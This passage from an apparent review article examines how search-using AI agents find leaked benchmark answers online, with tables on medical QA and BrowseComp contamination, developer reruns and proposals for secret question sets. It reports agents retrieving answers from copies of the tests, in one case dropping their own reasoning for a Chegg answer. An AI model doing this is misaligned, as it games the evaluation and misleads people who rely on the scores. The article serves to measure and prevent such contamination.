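| Question set | Questions | Explicit answer found (%) | Accuracy without search (%) | Accuracy with search (%) | With search, no suspicious address (%) |
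|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7 | 89.0 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7 | 92.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3 | 72.5 | 87.3 | 90.2 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9 | 28.5 | 40.6 | 37.6 |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 2.0 | 15.4 | 24.8 | 20.8 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0 | 73.2 | 76.2 | 74.4 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4 percentage points. Their estimate comes from HLE-149, a set of biology and chemistry questions, where the agent scored 24.8 percent overall and 20.8 percent on questions without a suspicious web address. But the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, so the explicit leaks that Wang and colleagues detected can explain at most two of the four points.

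The rest of the gap is weak evidence of cheating. The list of suspicious patterns includes words as common as "test" and "question", so an ordinary page about blood tests could match. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did worse on questions where it came across a suspicious address, possibly because it searches longer on hard questions and so has more chances to find one.

MedMCQA provides stronger evidence because the agent found explicit answers to 507 of its questions. The agent got about 95 percent of these right, compared with about 85 percent of the others. Leaving out the 507 questions would lower its score by roughly 2.6 points. The leaks could have inflated the score by more or less than this, since the comparison uses different questions instead of the same ones with the leaks blocked.

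The agent's records also show that, on MedMCQA, its tentative answer was correct 19 percent of the time just before it found an explicit leak and 79 percent just after. The first figure is low partly because the researchers counted a step with no tentative answer as wrong. In one MedQA example, the agent found the answer on the homework site Chegg and dropped its own line of reasoning.

### Systems that hide their searches

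Commercial agents are harder to audit because they reveal much less. Gemini Deep Research, for example, provides its answer, a summary and the addresses of the pages it visited, but not its full search process. Wang and colleagues had to match each question against the visited pages and check the matches by hand. They could not see when the agent found an answer or whether finding it changed the agent's conclusion. Testing these agents is also expensive. Gemini cost $200 for a sample of no more than 200 questions, while Tongyi cost $384 for all 6,803.

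Gemini visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. Step Deep Research, another commercial agent, did so for nine. But Gemini scored 97 percent without search and 99 percent with it, so a high leak rate does not necessarily mean a badly inflated score.

Han and colleagues found that agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools could not read the site's previews. Gemini's result on MedQA shows that an audit of one site can miss leaks on many others.

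A third commercial agent, Valyu, had no detected leaks on MedQA, perhaps because it relies on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. Wang and colleagues then tested it on 100 questions from PubMedQA, which come from PubMed articles. Valyu found the question and answer together for 65 of them according to the paper's appendix, but 78 percent according to its main text. A doctor who asked such a question would want the agent to find the article, but finding it spoils a test of medical reasoning.

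### Leaked answers to BrowseComp

The answers to BrowseComp have also leaked. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) audited five open models that search the live web. A program picked out searches and pages that mentioned the benchmark or a site known to host it, and a language model then checked whether the returned text matched the question. The researchers also measured accuracy while blocking these pages and any answer files on the test computer.

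| Model | Attempts with a leak (%) | Accuracy on those, leak open / blocked (%) | Overall accuracy, leak open / blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1 | 77.8 / 51.9 | 71.3 / 70.8 |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8 | 86.9 / 75.4 | 70.2 / 69.6 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3 | 89.1 / 62.2 | 68.6 / 65.9 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3 | 81.0 / 76.2 | 64.2 / 64.1 |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2 | 91.6 / 46.5 | 63.4 / 58.3 |

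For Agents-A1, the formula gives 0.112 × (91.6 − 46.5), or 5.1 points, which matches the measured drop. Marking every affected answer wrong would have lowered its score by about ten points, although it could answer nearly half of those questions without the leak.

The five models in the table stay in the same order after blocking, but Agents-A1 falls behind Glasseeker-9B, a model outside the table built by Pang and colleagues. Agents-A1 was 1.8 points ahead before blocking and 3.3 points behind afterward. Pang and colleagues have an obvious interest in that result, but they have released their blocking software and code, so others can check it.

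Developers have found leaks in their own results too. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an improved detection program flagged 11 BrowseComp answers from a multi-agent version of the model. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. Eight answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. Anthropic also reran 11 questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five answers were still correct, and the score fell from 82.62 to 82.07 percent.

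These corrections are small. But the original program had missed all these cases, and the improved one may have missed others.

### Blocking sites and testing without search

Most developers can block known sources of leaks fairly easily. For HLE, Anthropic blocks a published list of sites, then has another Claude model check the record of every attempt for leaks. People review the attempts it flags, and confirmed cases count as wrong. Another team can reuse the list, though it will need to add sites as new copies of the questions appear.

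Blocking more pages removes more copies of leaked answers, but also more useful pages. Han and colleagues tried limiting searches to pages published before each benchmark came out. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, but this could be because the agents lost access to leaked answers or to legitimate new sources. The filter also depends on publication dates, which some pages lack.

Benchmark authors have tried to keep their questions out of training data by adding a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that developers can search for to find and exclude documents containing the questions. Han and colleagues found copies of HLE and GPQA with the string removed. Both benchmarks also require users to request access on Hugging Face, but a user with access can still upload an open copy. Anthropic describes removing test questions from training data as "not an exact science", and suspects that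 contamination may have inflated Claude Opus 4.6's score of 99.79 percent on a 2025 mathematics competition.

Testing a model without search shows how much it can answer from memory. ALCE included such a test of ChatGPT. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28 percent of BrowseComp's questions without search, while a group of smaller open models averaged 1.5 percent.

A correct answer from memory doesn't prove that the model has seen the benchmark, as *LiveBrowseComp* points out. The model may have learned the facts from other training data. MiniMax M2.5's no-search score of 44.5 percent on BrowseComp also uses a lenient scoring rule, which counts a question as answered if any of four attempts was correct.

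Subtracting the no-search score from the search score does not isolate searching ability either, because a model that answers fewer questions from memory has more left to gain. By the same four-attempt measure, MiniMax M2.5 gained 28.5 points from search on BrowseComp, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 49.4 points from a starting score of 20.4. As a share of the questions each model could not answer from memory, the gains are much closer, at about 51 and 62 percent.

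Agents also draw on memory when choosing what to search for. *LiveBrowseComp* traced agents' queries on BrowseComp-Plus and found that in more than half of them, the key information had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. An agent can therefore guess an answer and use the search tool only to confirm it, even on a perfectly screened corpus.

### Open and secret questions

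Publishing a benchmark lets other people find its mistakes. Reviewers created HLE-149 by going through part of HLE and removing questions that were wrong, ambiguous or in conflict with the literature. Anthropic found that GraphWalks, a public test of reasoning over long inputs, gave no credit for a correct empty answer, and that some versions had 24 errors in the answer key. Publication also lets other people reuse a benchmark. Vuong and colleagues could test their agent program on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions because the answers and evidence labels were public.

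Audits of leaked answers also need to be open, but openness can spread the leaks. Han and colleagues released their complete logs so that others could check their findings, while warning that published search logs can expose a benchmark's questions. They also asked for several unauthorised copies of HLE to be removed or restricted, which protects the test but may stop another team from reproducing their results.

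Keeping questions secret is the most direct protection against both kinds of contamination. The ARC Prize Foundation does this with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and reported Claude Opus 4.6's scores on its private questions. Anthropic had trained the model on the public puzzles from the first version of the test, which would have made a score on those puzzles hard to interpret. However, outsiders have to trust the foundation's questions and scoring. Testing a commercial model also weakens secrecy, because the tester has to send the questions to the model's provider, and a search agent may pass parts of them to a search engine.

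Replacing the questions regularly is a compromise. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to write questions about recent events from live web pages. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 46.2 percent of them with search and only 9.0 percent without it. Automation makes new questions easy to produce, but they need checking. When people reviewed 400 of the 800 questions, they found faults in the evidence or wording of about one in eight. The current set is also on Hugging Face, so it can leak like any other public set.

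For a benchmark with a fixed corpus, organisers could publish the documents, the retriever, the scoring code and half of the questions. They would keep the other half secret, have a few outside reviewers check it in confidence, and release it when new questions replace it. Other teams could then reproduce the results on the public questions and inspect the secret ones later.

Organisers could also use this arrangement to test for leaks. If they assigned questions to the two halves at random, a model that had never seen any of them should score about the same on both. With 400 questions in each half, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about six points. A model that did much better on the public half had probably learned some of its answers. The comparison could not detect a model that had trained on the documents themselves, because that would help it equally on both halves.
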